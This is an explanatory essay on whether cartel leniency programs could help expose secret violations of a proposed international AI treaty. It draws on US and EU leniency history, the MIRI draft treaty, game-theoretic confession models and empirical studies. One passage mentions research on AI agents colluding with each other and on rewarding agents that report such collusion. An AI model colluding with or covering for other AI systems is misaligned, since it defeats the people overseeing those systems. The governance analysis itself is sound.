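# Cartel leniency as a model for exposing secret violations of an AI treaty

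## How cartel leniency works and what an AI treaty would forbid

A cartel is a secret agreement among competing firms to fix prices, rig bids or divide markets. The government agencies that police cartels, called competition authorities, have trouble finding them because the people who know about a cartel mostly profit from it. One of their main tools is the leniency program, a published offer to reduce or cancel penalties for cartel members that confess and cooperate. The largest reward is immunity, a full release from the penalties the authority could impose, and normally only the first firm to confess can get it. Some researchers now want governments to agree on limits to AI development. Such an agreement would face a similar problem, because several firms, executives or states might help hide a violation. An offer modeled on cartel leniency might persuade one of them to report it.

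Cartels depend on secrecy and grudging trust. Suppose three cement makers that would charge 100 a tonne in open competition agree to charge 120. All three gain, but each could gain more by secretly selling at 115 and taking customers from the other two. Those two cannot sue, because courts do not enforce illegal contracts. Members therefore have to watch one another's sales and threaten whoever cheats, usually with a price war. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the conditions that favor such collusion: a few participants who deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do, high stakes, barriers to entry, a credible way to punish cheats, and weak outside monitoring.

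Every cartel member also collects evidence against the others by taking part. It has meeting notes, messages, tables of agreed quotas, and staff who attended the meetings. Without a leniency program, a firm has little use for this evidence, because handing it over means being fined along with everybody else. The program makes the evidence valuable to the firm, especially if it is the first to hand it over.

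The reward for confessing first depends on the country. In the United States price fixing is a crime, so immunity protects the firm from criminal charges and the staff it covers from prison. In the European Union the penalty is a fine on the firm, and immunity cancels it. In 2016 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for a long-running cartel. MAN paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel, and Idowu and colleagues put its saving at about €1.2 billion. Volvo/Renault, Daimler and Iveco received smaller reductions, depending on how early and how much they helped.

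Customers who overpaid can still sue a firm that has immunity. In return for immunity, the firm must stop taking part in the cartel, hand over its documents, produce its witnesses and keep cooperating while the authority pursues the other members. The American policy also requires restitution to victims where possible, and the company itself must confess, so admissions by a few employees are not enough.

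### The American policy of 1978 and its revision in 1993

The United States had the first leniency program, but the first version barely worked, drawing about one application a year. Under that 1978 policy, the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice, which prosecutes cartels, could choose not to prosecute a firm that confessed. Because the decision was up to prosecutors, a company's lawyers could not tell the board what the company would get for confessing.

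In 1993 the Division rewrote the policy to make immunity automatic for the first firm to report before an investigation began, provided that it met the published conditions. Lawyers could now predict whether a client would qualify. A firm could also obtain immunity after an investigation had begun, if no other firm had qualified and the Division did not yet have enough evidence to make a conviction likely. News of an investigation could therefore set off a race among cartel members to report first.

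The revision also gave immunity to directors, officers and employees who admitted their part and cooperated, provided their firm qualified before an investigation. This protection matters because a firm cannot confess in much detail without the managers who ran the cartel, and managers who expect to go to prison have good reason to tell their employer nothing. Applications rose steeply after 1993, though that does not by itself show that a program deters or exposes more cartels.

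Other countries copied the idea. The European Commission adopted its first program in 1996 and in 2002 moved closer to the American model, which assures immunity to the first firm to come forward. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, collects data from competition authorities well beyond its own membership. Its report *A Decade of OECD Competition Trends, Data and Insights* counts 61 of 66 jurisdictions with a leniency program in force. Ten of them introduced theirs in the last ten years, and Ireland was the most recent, in 2023.

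### AI agreements in December 2026

No treaty limits the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In September 2026 the United States and China, which lead the field, announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither quoted passage limits what anyone may build. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that the dialogue had started, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik.

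So there is nothing yet to violate, and anyone designing a leniency offer has to work from drafts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a detailed one in November 2025. Its authors, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until it is safe to do so. Their fifteen articles measure training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while it trains a model, and measure hardware against Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The main rules are these:

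| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Permitted training above 10²² FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s | Only in a declared facility open to inspection |
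| Transfer of AI chips | 14 days' notice, then approval |
| Research on stronger or cheaper training of general-purpose AI, decentralized training, or better AI chips | Monitoring or ban |

These limits are tight. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the computation that the draft would allow for a new model. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so a well-funded university laboratory could own a cluster that the rules cover. The draft allows for exceptions, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

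The treaty would depend heavily on declarations. Within 120 days, each state would have to gather its covered chips into declared facilities and submit a register of their location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where available. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. A violation could be a forbidden training run or a warehouse of chips missing from the register.

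States could cheat on a milder treaty in the same way. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider a wide range of possible rules, including safety tests before deployment. For any of these rules, they divide verification into two tasks: confirming that a state's declared uses of large-scale computing are what it claims, and confirming that it has no undeclared ones.

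An international body that does this checking is called an inspectorate. In the MIRI draft it is the Coalition Technical Body, which sits under an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. A state that suspects another can ask for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The Council must approve the visit by consensus, and the host must then give access within 24 hours. As the draft is worded, the American or the Chinese government could block an inspection of its own territory. Both governments would also keep using their own intelligence services to look for cheating.

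Each state, rather than the inspectorate, must penalize researchers and organizations in its territory that carry out restricted research. The Council can respond to a state that breaks the rules by demanding extra monitoring, making it give up hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending stronger measures. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes measures ranging from trade restrictions and visa bans to cyber or military action as a last resort. The Antitrust Division can promise immunity because it decides whom to prosecute. A MIRI-style inspectorate would have no penalties of its own to waive, so its promise of immunity would be worth little unless national prosecutors had to honor it.

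### What the drafts offer to people who report

To get information from insiders, the tenth article of the MIRI draft protects whistleblowers, individuals who report a violation whether or not they took part in it. The article covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and researchers who in good faith give credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. It also covers relatives and close associates whom the disclosure puts at risk. States must prevent retaliation against them, from dismissal and blacklisting to imprisonment and violence. Nondisclosure agreements have no force against a protected report. The inspectorate must run secure, confidential channels that allow anonymous reports, and states must offer whistleblowers and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, along with travel documents and safe transit.

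Scher and colleagues wrote these terms with a gap in nuclear arms control in mind. Neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the inspection system built on it protects informants from retaliation by their own governments.

One clause may undercut the protection by requiring the inspectorate to pass all the information it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. The same article also requires it to keep a whistleblower's identity secret unless disclosure is strictly necessary. A Chinese engineer reporting a Chinese violation, or an American reporting an American one, would want to know which rule prevails, but the commentary on the article does not settle this.

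These measures protect a person from retaliation for speaking, but they don't give immunity from punishment for the violation itself. An engineer who helped run a forbidden training job needs both protections.

The draft comes closest to leniency in its list of prohibited retaliation, which includes "civil or criminal actions". An engineer who reported a violation and was then prosecuted for taking part in it could argue that those words bar the prosecution. The commentary gives this argument some support, since it states that reports are expected from people involved in secret violations and that the aim is to make reporting safer for them. A prosecutor would answer that the charge concerns the training run and that the state would have brought it even without the report. Few defense lawyers would advise a client to confess in reliance on that phrase because, as under the 1978 American policy,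 the client could not know the result before confessing.

Firms get less protection than people do. The article protects "individuals", and the duty to penalize organizations for restricted research has no exception for one that comes forward. A government that discovers a training run above the limits must halt it and report it to the inspectorate, but the draft does not reduce the consequences for a government that does so. MIRI's summary of all fifteen articles contains no immunity provision for anyone.

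A sister draft treaty accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. The whistleblower terms in its *Article X* are almost identical and likewise include no immunity clause. (It does let a majority of its council approve an inspection, which would make a veto harder.)

Research on how to verify an AI treaty has the same gap. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programs as one of six layers of verification, alongside others such as monitoring devices attached to chips. To help an employee under surveillance get a message out, they suggest that the state might have to send relevant staff on routine visits to a building secured by the other side, so that a visit would not identify anyone as an informant. To encourage reports, they suggest anonymity, training, financial rewards and asylum. They do not suggest immunity for accomplices,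 although they identify accomplices as the weak point. They concede that a determined state might divide up the work so well, and choose such loyal staff, that everyone involved lies.

Some evidence suggests that people who took part in wrongdoing do come forward. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew thirty cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and judged that six to ten of these whistleblowers (20% to 33%) had been complicit. All thirty cases are well known and the whistleblowers were heard, so they are weak evidence of how many accomplices stayed silent for fear of prosecution. The study's summary recommends that a future AI whistleblower office provide rewards, protection from retaliation, anonymity, enough staff to process tips, and advice for potential whistleblowers, but its recommendations do not include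 immunity.

The term "leniency" already has another use in AI research. Idowu and colleagues propose leniency for AI agents that report collusion by other agents, while a treaty would offer it to people, firms and states.

A hidden data center may need a chip supplier, a builder, an operator and a developer, and each of them could expose the rest, much as the members of a cartel can. The question is whether a firm promise of immunity for the first to report would make them distrust one another enough to destabilize their joint concealment, and which violators the promise would fail against. The hardest case is likely to be a state-directed violation, one that a government orders, because that government also controls the prosecutors, the border and the police, who can threaten the family of anyone who confesses.

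## Checking whether confession would pay

Suppose a developer and a data-center operator are hiding a training run that a treaty forbids. Either could report it, and neither knows what the other will do. To work out when a promise of immunity would lead one of them to confess, we need four quantities:

- V is what each party gains from the violation as long as neither confesses.
- F is the penalty that each party pays on conviction.
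- s is the chance of outside detection, meaning that the violation comes to light without a confession, for instance through inspection, intelligence or a complaint.
- q is the chance that the partner confesses, as estimated by the party making the decision.

The first party to confess pays nothing but gives up V, because the violation ends. If both confess at once, each has an even chance of being first and so expects to pay F/2. If outsiders catch a party, it pays F but keeps what it has already earned.

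Consider the developer's choice. If both stay silent, which has a chance of 1 − q, the developer gains V and loses sF on average. If the operator confesses, the silent developer pays F. Silence is therefore worth

(1 − q)(V − sF) − qF

A developer that confesses pays nothing if the operator stays silent, and F/2 on average if the operator confesses too. Confession is worth

−qF/2

As long as V is larger than sF, confession pays once

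q > (V − sF) / (V − sF + F/2)

The right-hand side is a threshold of distrust. Take some invented numbers: a penalty of 100, a gain of 30 and a 10% chance of outside detection. The developer then faces these average results:

| Developer's choice | Operator stays silent | Operator confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | +20 | −100 |
| Confess | 0 | −50 |

The developer does better by confessing if it puts the chance of the operator confessing above 20/70, or about 29%. At 20%, silence is worth −4 to the developer and confession −10, so it keeps quiet. At 40%, silence is worth −28 and confession −20, so it should go to the authority.

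The more likely outside detection is, the less the developer has to distrust the operator before confession pays. The threshold is 37.5% with no chance of outside detection and 17% when s is 0.2. It reaches zero when s is 0.3, because the expected penalty then cancels the whole gain from keeping the secret. Above 0.3, the developer should confess even if it is sure the operator will stay silent.

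Without leniency, a party that confesses pays 100 for certain, while one that stays silent pays at most 100 and may pay nothing. Confessing therefore never leaves a party better off, however little the two trust each other. Immunity changes this by making it much better to confess first than to have the other party confess first.

Immunity is often incomplete. For example, customers may still be able to sue a cartel member that confessed. If the first confessor still had to pay 30 of the 100, the threshold in the example would rise from 29% to 59%.

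### Distrust between the parties

At a 10% chance of outside detection, two outcomes are stable. If the developer and the operator trust each other, both stay silent and each expects to gain 20. If they don't, both confess and each expects to lose 50. Economists call this a coordination game because the best choice for each depends on what the other does.

At 40%, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If both stay silent, each loses 10 on average, but either can cut that loss to zero by confessing alone. Confessing is now the better choice whatever the other does, so both confess and lose 50 each.

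*Optimal Corporate Leniency Programs* (Harrington, 2008) describes the same switch, but there it results from changing the size of the discount. With little leniency, cartel members play a coordination game, in which they can all stay silent. With enough leniency, they face a prisoner's dilemma and race to confess.

In a coordination game, a designer has to guess which outcome the parties will settle on. Landeo and Spier (2018), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, study this problem for one-off offenses by small groups, such as insider trading. They find that small discounts are enough to make everybody report if the offenders settle on the less risky choice, but achieve nothing if they settle on the outcome that is best for them jointly. In the example above, confession is the less risky choice. A developer who has no idea what the operator will do, and so puts q at 50%,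 expects to lose 40 by staying silent and 25 by confessing.

The timing of the gain also matters. In a one-off offense, the violator may already have received the gain. If it can keep that gain after confessing, V drops out of the comparison, and any chance of outside detection makes confession with full immunity worthwhile. A developer that finished a forbidden training run and was paid for the model might be in this position. A developer that still earns money from the model is not, because confession would presumably end that income.

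### Why a party would confess later

A firm joins a cartel because it expects to do better by colluding than by confessing, and if nothing changes, it should still expect that a year later. Harrington points out that when economists assume a fixed chance of conviction, no cartel that forms in their models ever uses the leniency program. But real cartels do confess, and the natural explanation is that the chance of conviction has gone up since they formed.

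Opening an investigation can sharply raise a firm's chance of conviction. *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution* (Motta and Polo, 2003) contains the first full model of this process. In each period the authority may review an industry, and if it does, it has some chance of proving its case even if no firm cooperates. Suppose the chance of a review is 20% and the chance of proof is 50%. A firm then faces a 10% chance of conviction before any review and a 50% chance once one opens. With the penalty and gain used above, the same developer would need 29% distrust of its partner to confess before a review, but once one opened it would confess whatever it thought of its partner.

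In Motta and Polo's own model, every firm that confesses gets the discount, and cartel members can agree in advance to all confess if a review opens. These confessions shorten investigations and free staff to open new ones. But the discount also lowers the expected penalty for collusion, so Motta and Polo recommend leniency only when an authority lacks the resources to prevent cartels outright. The authority still needs enough resources to threaten a conviction. If it opened many reviews with tiny teams, firms would see that it could not prove a case without confessions and would stop confessing.

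Motta and Polo also find that an offer open only before an investigation has no effect, because firms have learned nothing new since they decided to collude. Spagnolo, in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, traces this result to the assumption that a firm which cheats on its cartel can neither be convicted for its past collusion nor report its former partners. Without that assumption, early leniency gives a cheating firm protection it would otherwise lack. The European record also counts against the result, since about half of all applications after the 2002 reform came in under the rules for firms that report before an investigation. Motta and Polo give a good reason to keep an offer open after an investigation begins, but not to withhold it until then.

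A party may also change its mind because it suspects that its partner has heard bad news. Harrington's *Corporate Leniency Programs When Firms Have Private Information* gives the example of Archer Daniels Midland, an American food processor that was in both a citric acid cartel and a sodium gluconate cartel. When it learned that prosecutors were investigating citric acid, it had reason to worry about sodium gluconate too. Its partners in sodium gluconate may not have known about the investigation.

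Harrington models two firms whose cartel has already collapsed. Each has a private impression of how strong the authority's case is. A firm that thinks the case is weak may still confess, because the other firm may think it is strong and confess first. Harrington calls this the pre-emption effect, and it magnifies any increase in the threat of prosecution. In one example, the first firm to confess still pays half the fine, and the authority's case is either certain to succeed or certain to fail. When the chance that the case is certain to succeed rises from 20% to 30%, the chance of conviction rises by 13.5 percentage points.

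An authority that raids two firms should therefore usually not tell either what it found at the other, provided that the discount is generous. An inspectorate that copied an operator's records could likewise withhold its findings from the developer. *Prosecution and Leniency Programs* (Sauvagnat, 2010) shows that an authority can obtain confessions even when it knows that its investigation will find nothing, because the firms cannot tell a hopeless case from a strong one. This bluff presumably works only if some of the authority's other cases are strong.

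### Whether immunity also makes violations cheaper

Immunity lowers somebody's penalty, so it could encourage the conduct it is meant to expose. Harrington separates three effects of a larger discount.

One effect of leniency is to make cheating on a cartel more attractive, which makes the cartel harder to hold together. A cement maker that plans to undercut the agreed price can report the cartel at the same time and avoid the fine.

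The second effect helps the cartel, because its members know that one of them will escape the fine if the danger becomes serious. In a three-firm cartel with a fine of 100 and full immunity for the first confessor, each firm expects to pay about 67 if they all race to confess, rather than 100. This lower expected fine makes it less costly to keep colluding.

The third effect is that the race to confess raises expected penalties. Suppose that this three-firm cartel has broken down, the authority has a 35% chance of convicting its members unaided, and the first confessor would still pay 40. Nobody confesses, because each firm expects to lose only 35 by waiting. If the authority cuts the first confessor's payment to 30, confessing becomes better than waiting, so all three rush to confess and conviction becomes certain. Each firm then expects to pay about 77, even though the authority has become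 more lenient.

Harrington finds that waiving the whole penalty for the first confessor minimizes collusion under plausible conditions, such as in an industry where every chance of conviction between 0 and 100% is equally likely. In one constructed exception, the best policy makes the first confessor pay 57% of the fine, but full immunity does almost as well. Harrington also finds that later confessors should get no discount, because it would reduce the penalties of members who stayed loyal to the cartel without giving a member who cheats on it any further reason to report.

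The effect on cheats may not carry over well to AI. A cement maker can undercut its partners and report them on the same day, but an operator hiding a training run has no obvious equivalent. Without that effect, the case for full immunity depends on whether the race to confess raises expected penalties by more than immunity lowers them. In Harrington's model, either effect can be larger, depending on how the chance of conviction varies.

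### Rewards paid from the other members' fines

An authority could go beyond immunity and pay the first confessor. In *Divide et Impera*, Spagnolo proposes funding the reward from the fines on the other cartel members. In theory, if the fines are high enough, this deters every cartel at no cost to the public.

In the two-party example with no outside detection, a developer that trusts its partner completely gains 30 by staying silent and nothing by confessing. A reward of 31, taken from the operator's fine of 100, makes confession the better choice whatever the operator does. The operator can work this out too, so neither should agree to a secret violation in the first place. If nobody does, the authority has no reward to pay and nothing to inspect. The reward must stay below the total of the other members' fines, or a group could profit by taking turns to confess.

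This result is remarkable because, in the standard theory of punishment, even an unlimited fine deters nobody if the chance of detection is zero. Spagnolo admits to having strong views on the subject and doesn't claim to be objective. Motta and Polo leave rewards out of their model because paying firms that have colluded is generally politically infeasible. Some authorities do pay informants, but on a much smaller scale. South Korea's first such reward, in 2005, was about $63,700 for evidence against a welding rod cartel, according to Sauvagnat. Rewards also give people a reason to invent evidence.

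For AI, the size of the gain may be a bigger obstacle. If the developer expected to gain 500 from the hidden run and trusted its partner, it would not confess even if it were paid the operator's entire fine of 100. The fines would have to be much larger, and the violators would have to be able to pay them. Under the MIRI draft, national governments would collect the fines, so they would also have to agree to pass them on to a confessor, who might be foreign.

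### When nobody expects to be caught

Harrington and Chang (2015), in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer* Cartels?, put the point bluntly: with no prospect of conviction, no firm applies for leniency. If the prospect is slight, few apply, and if it is high, they race. (Their main subject is how a program that draws many applications can still leave an economy with more cartels.)

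This is consistent with the two-party example, where the threshold is 37.5% even with no outside detection. Harrington explicitly assumes that each party expects the other to choose the outcome that is best for them jointly. That makes q zero, so both stay silent, and there is no outside threat to start the distrust that could raise q to 37.5%. Real people may be warier. In *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011) found that fines deterred laboratory cartels even at zero outside detection, especially with leniency. A treaty designer would be unwise to count on such wariness among parties who chose each other for their loyalty.

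Harrington and Chang also calculate the chance of conviction by multiplying three probabilities: that someone discovers the cartel, that the authority investigates it, and that the investigation succeeds. If each is 50%, the chance of conviction is only 12.5%. The same arithmetic would apply to an AI treaty. Satellite pictures of a suspicious building would not worry its operator much if the host government could veto an inspection.

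### Conditions for an AI scheme

An immunity offer for AI violations would have to meet five conditions.

1. Several parties must share the secret and be able to decide for themselves whether to confess. A developer that owns its chips, building and power supply has no outside partner to fear, although its own staff might still report it. More partners mean more risk. If four partners each have an independent 8% chance of confessing, the chance that at least one does is 28%, close to the threshold in the first example. If one security service watches all four, their chances are not independent and may all be close to zero.

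2. Each party must face a penalty of its own, which the authority can cancel for one and keep for the others. A chip supplier that confessed could still lose its export markets if its country came under trade restrictions because of the confession. Nor does the two-party model include what a home government might do to the confessor in revenge.

3. A confession must supply evidence that convicts the others. Motta and Polo assume that any one firm's documents are enough to convict the whole cartel. Suppose instead that the operator's evidence gave only an even chance of convicting a silent developer. The developer would then lose 50 on average if the operator confessed, exactly what it would lose by confessing at the same time. It would have no reason to race, and with the numbers in the first example confession would never pay. Landeo and Spier find that in cases of weak evidence it can help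 to offer the second confessor a smaller discount. In an AI case, strong evidence might be chip serial numbers, power contracts or training logs that inspectors could check on site.

4. The promise must be credible, so it has to bind national prosecutors. A developer that saw a 30% chance of prosecutors ignoring its immunity would be in the same position, on average, as one that still had to pay 30 of the 100. It would need 59% distrust before confessing, about twice the original figure.

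5. The parties must see a real chance that someone will catch them without a confession. In the example, that chance has to reach 30% before a developer that fully trusts its partner has any reason to talk. If the hidden run were worth 80 to it rather than 30, the chance would have to reach 80%.

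## Judging how well leniency has worked against cartels

Leniency can be said to work if firms confess, if their confessions expose cartels the authority did not know about, or if the economy ends up with fewer cartels. Firms clearly do confess. Leniency also exposes unknown cartels, though fewer than the number of confessions suggests, because many firms confess after an investigation has opened or after their cartel has ended. Whether leniency reduces the number of cartels matters most to a treaty designer, but this remains unproven. Most studies suggest that it does, but they rely on estimates because nobody can observe how many cartels exist.

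### Confessions

By 2005 the reformed American program was receiving roughly two applications a month. Harrington and Chang report similar activity elsewhere. Germany received 122 applications between 2000 and 2005, and South Africa was receiving about three a month by 2009–10. In 2008, cartel members queued outside the Spanish authority's offices a week before its program opened, each hoping to be the first in its cartel to apply.

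Some programs, however, draw few or no confessions. In *The future of leniency programmes*, a background paper for the OECD, Lapenta (2023) reports that six OECD countries had each received more than 100 applications since 2015, while 70% had received fewer than 50 and four had received none. Of 13 programs in Latin America and the Caribbean, only three drew at least one application a year.

### Cartels that the authority did not know about

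In the United States, most confessions seem to come too late to expose a cartel. *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement* (Zhou, 2016) cites an estimate by the economists Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall that 80 to 90% of American applications arrived after the Justice Department had opened an investigation. By then the Department had done the work of discovering the cartel, though the confessions may still have supplied the evidence for a conviction.

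The European figures look similar, but they don't show how many cartels leniency exposed, because the EU also gives discounts to firms that confess later. Of the 338 applications Zhou counts in the European Commission's cartel decisions from 1996 to 2014, 184 (54%) came after an investigation opened. If one firm reveals a cartel and three others apply after the raids, 75% of the applications are late even though leniency exposed the cartel.

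Counting cartels gives a better measure. The Commission received an application before its investigation in only 24% of the cartels detected between July 1996 and February 2002. In February 2002 it made immunity automatic for the first firm to report before an investigation, and the share then nearly tripled. This is good evidence that a guaranteed offer exposes more cartels than a discretionary one. Late followers probably explain less of the American estimate, because the American policy gives immunity to only one firm per cartel.

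Leniency plays a larger role in other counts. Lapenta cites a review of the Commission's decisions from 2006 to 2017 in which all but two investigations began with an immunity applicant. In Spain, 36 of 86 cartel decisions between 2010 and 2022 were based on leniency applications. These shares are hard to interpret, though, because a high share can also result from an authority finding almost no cartels by itself.

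Investigations can also prompt confessions about other cartels. Zhou looked at 176 leniency applications from cartels that shared members with another cartel. In 78 of them (44%), the firm applied within six months of a raid on another cartel that involved at least one of the same firms. Archer Daniels Midland's partners in the sodium gluconate cartel might also have applied for leniency if they had known about the citric acid investigation. An inspection of one data-center operator might likewise alarm every developer hiding a violation in that operator's buildings.

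Zhou's statistical analysis confirms this knock-on effect. However, the start of an investigation did not raise the rate of applications in the market under investigation, where Motta and Polo's model implies the reaction should be strongest. Firms also did not hurry to apply after another member of their cartel had confessed. The average gap between applications in the same cartel was about 32 weeks, and the median was about 16.

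Many of the cartels that leniency exposes have already ended. Gärtner and Zhou (2012), in *Is There Really a Race to the Enforcer's Door?*, found that firms often apply long after their cartel has collapsed. Harrington and Chang cite a count of 110 European Commission cases with a leniency recipient between 1996 and 2012, only 13 of which involved an application before the cartel had ended. *An Empirical Assessment of the European Commission's Cartel Prosecutions, 2010–2019* gives a more favorable figure. In about half of the cartels it covers, the firms appeared to have stopped colluding before the whistleblower came forward. The difference could reflect a real improvement or different ways of dating the end of a cartel.

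A competition authority can still fine the members of a cartel after a late confession. Under an AI treaty, a confession made after a developer had finished training a forbidden model would come too late to prevent the training, although it might help inspectors find copies of the model.

### Estimating how many cartels remain

An authority that discovers 10 cartels a year could be finding 10% of 100 cartels or 2% of 500. If discoveries double after a leniency program starts, the authority may have become better at finding cartels, or there may be more of them to find.

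Economists try to separate these possibilities by looking at how cartel discoveries change over time. Suppose an economy has 100 cartels, 10 new ones form each year, and the authority finds and ends 10% of them a year, so the total stays at 100. A leniency program then doubles the detection rate to 20%. The authority finds 20 cartels in the first year and 18 in the second, and discoveries keep falling as the number of cartels shrinks. They settle at 10 a year when only 50 cartels remain. If the program also deters firms from forming cartels, discoveries eventually fall below 10. A successful program should therefore produce a jump in discoveries followed by a decline.

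Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, looked for this pattern in all the charges American prosecutors filed in cartel cases over 20 years. According to Lapenta, discoveries jumped immediately after the 1993 reform and then quickly returned to their earlier level. The jump remained after Miller allowed for the state of the economy, the Antitrust Division's budget and the size of fines. Miller concludes that the data are consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence.

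The jump in discoveries is more persuasive evidence than the decline. A new leniency offer may draw out a backlog of confessions about old cartels, and once that backlog clears, discoveries will drop even if firms are forming just as many new cartels. Miller's method also depends on detected cartels resembling undetected ones. And because the evidence comes from a single reform in a single country, other changes at about the same time are hard to rule out as causes.

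Another approach is to measure how long detected cartels lasted. If detection improves, the weakest cartels break up at once, and the authority may never learn of them. The cartels it does find come from the more stable ones that remain, so their average duration rises at first. Later, as collusion becomes harder for all cartels, the average should fall.

Zhou (2011), in *Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels*, tested this on 126 cartels that the Commission detected between 1985 and 2011. The average life of detected cartels rose after the 2002 reform, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts a later fall, but there was almost no European data on it because only five of the cartels had formed after the reform. Zhou relied instead on 40 American cartels that formed after the United States changed its own policy.

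The EU's first leniency program, from 1996, looks weaker. Brenner's *An empirical study of the European corporate leniency program* (2009) found that investigations became about a year and a half shorter, but found no sign in the number or duration of detected cartels that the program had destabilized them. The study used 61 cartels from 1990 to 2003, according to *The EU Leniency Programme and Recidivism* (2014).

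Brenner and Zhou could both be right, because the 1996 program did not guarantee immunity and the 2002 program did. The discretionary American policy of 1978 also drew little response, which fits this explanation. But part of the disagreement may come from method, because the two studies define the short run differently. Brenner uses the first three years of the program, while Zhou uses all the cartels that formed before the reform.

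*Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability* (Borrell, García and colleagues, 2024) has a stronger design because it adds a comparison group. Cartels that affected trade between EU countries could use the EU program from 1996, but cartels confined to Spain had no leniency offer until 2008, so each group helps show what would have happened to the other without leniency. Across 227 cases, the average life of detected cartels rose 98% in the short run and then fell 57% in the long run.

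Some of that long-run fall may come from the sample's end date. A cartel that formed in 2010 and appears in data ending in 2018 cannot have lasted more than eight years, while one that formed in 1980 could have lasted thirty. The comparison between the EU and Spain should remove some, but perhaps not all, of this bias. Borrell and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether leniency has made undetected cartels more stable.

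The earlier studies they review also had mixed results. Studies of Korea and South Africa found signs that leniency shortened cartels in the long run, while another study of EU cartels found no significant effect on duration.

### Profits, mergers and laboratory cartels

If leniency breaks up cartels, prices should fall, and so should the profits of firms that were colluding. Economists can measure profits without knowing which firms were in a cartel. In *The effects of global leniency programs on margins and mergers* (2019), Dong, Massa and Žaldokas measured the profits of 54,189 firms in 63 countries and territories between 1990 and 2012. Countries passed leniency laws in different years, which let the researchers compare firms in a country that had just passed one with firms in countries that had not.

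Gross margins, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what a firm sells, fell by 14.8% relative to their average before the law. A fall of that size would take a 30% margin to about 25.6%. The result also held in a comparison of similar firms in similar countries, and in a test of leniency laws in a firm's export markets rather than its home country.

This is probably the best evidence that leniency reduces collusion, because it does not depend on which cartels the authorities happened to catch. But the effect is surprisingly large for a sample in which most firms had presumably never joined a cartel. Governments often reform several parts of competition or trade policy together, and some of the other reforms may also have reduced margins. The test using export markets makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

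Dong and colleagues also found that firms replaced some of their cartels with mergers. The value of a firm's mergers in a year rose from 0.6% to 1.3% of its total assets after a leniency law passed. Share prices of likely customers fell when their suppliers announced these mergers, which suggests that investors expected the customers to pay more. Two merged firms can legally set a common price, and neither has to fear that the other will confess. An AI developer could similarly remove a possible informant by buying its data-center operator.

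In a laboratory, researchers can see every cartel, including those that nobody reports. In the most relevant experiment, by Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, fines deterred cartels even without outside detection. Harrington and Chang suggest that a participant in this situation would confess only if they feared that the other would confess, and that this fear makes sense only if the other shares it.

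Experiments generally find fewer cartels under leniency, but in some of them the cartels that still form charge higher prices. Experiments are weaker evidence about partners who have worked together for years and have much more to lose.

### How leniency could leave more cartels

Most models of leniency assume that it doesn't affect the authority's other work. Harrington and Chang drop that assumption. In their model, most confessions come from cartels that are collapsing anyway, but handling each confession still takes staff time, which leaves less for other cases, including those against cartels that are still operating.

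To see how this could happen, imagine 100 cartels, of which 20 collapse by themselves during the year. Without leniency, the authority discovers and investigates one cartel in five and wins half of its cases. With leniency, all 20 collapsed cartels produce a confession and a certain conviction, and each of these cases takes half as much work as an ordinary one. The authority has the same staff as before, so its chance of winning an ordinary case falls. These are invented numbers:

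| | Without leniency | With leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Cases against collapsed cartels | 4 | 20 |
| Cases against active cartels | 16 | 16 |
| Workload, measured in ordinary cases | 20 | 26 |
| Chance of winning an ordinary case | 50% | 38% |
| Total convictions | 10 | 26 |
| Active cartels shut down | 8 | 6 |

Convictions more than double, so the authority could report a record year even though it shuts down fewer of the cartels that are still overcharging customers.

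Whether the workload rises depends on how much work a confession saves. Without leniency, a collapsed cartel has a one-in-five chance of becoming an ordinary case, so it adds a fifth of a case on average. With leniency, it always adds a case, though an easier one. The workload therefore rises if a leniency case takes more than a fifth of the work of an ordinary case, and in the table it takes half.

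Leniency also has a deterrent effect that works against this. Members of a collapsed cartel used to face a 10% chance of conviction, and with leniency their conviction is certain, although one of them escapes the penalty. If penalties are heavy, this prospect may stop enough cartels from forming to outweigh the loss of other enforcement, but if they are light, the economy may end up with more cartels. In the model, this can happen even if the authority chooses the optimal number of ordinary cases, provided it accepts every leniency case.

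Harrington and Chang argue that these conditions are plausible. Chile capped penalties at around $25 million per defendant while pursuing a suspected cartel in a chicken market with annual sales of about $1 billion. In 2007 the Commission's cartel directorate had around 60 staff and 50 open cartel cases. Kai-Uwe Kühn, who has served as the Commission's chief economist, said in 2010 that leniency cases seemed to take as long as others.

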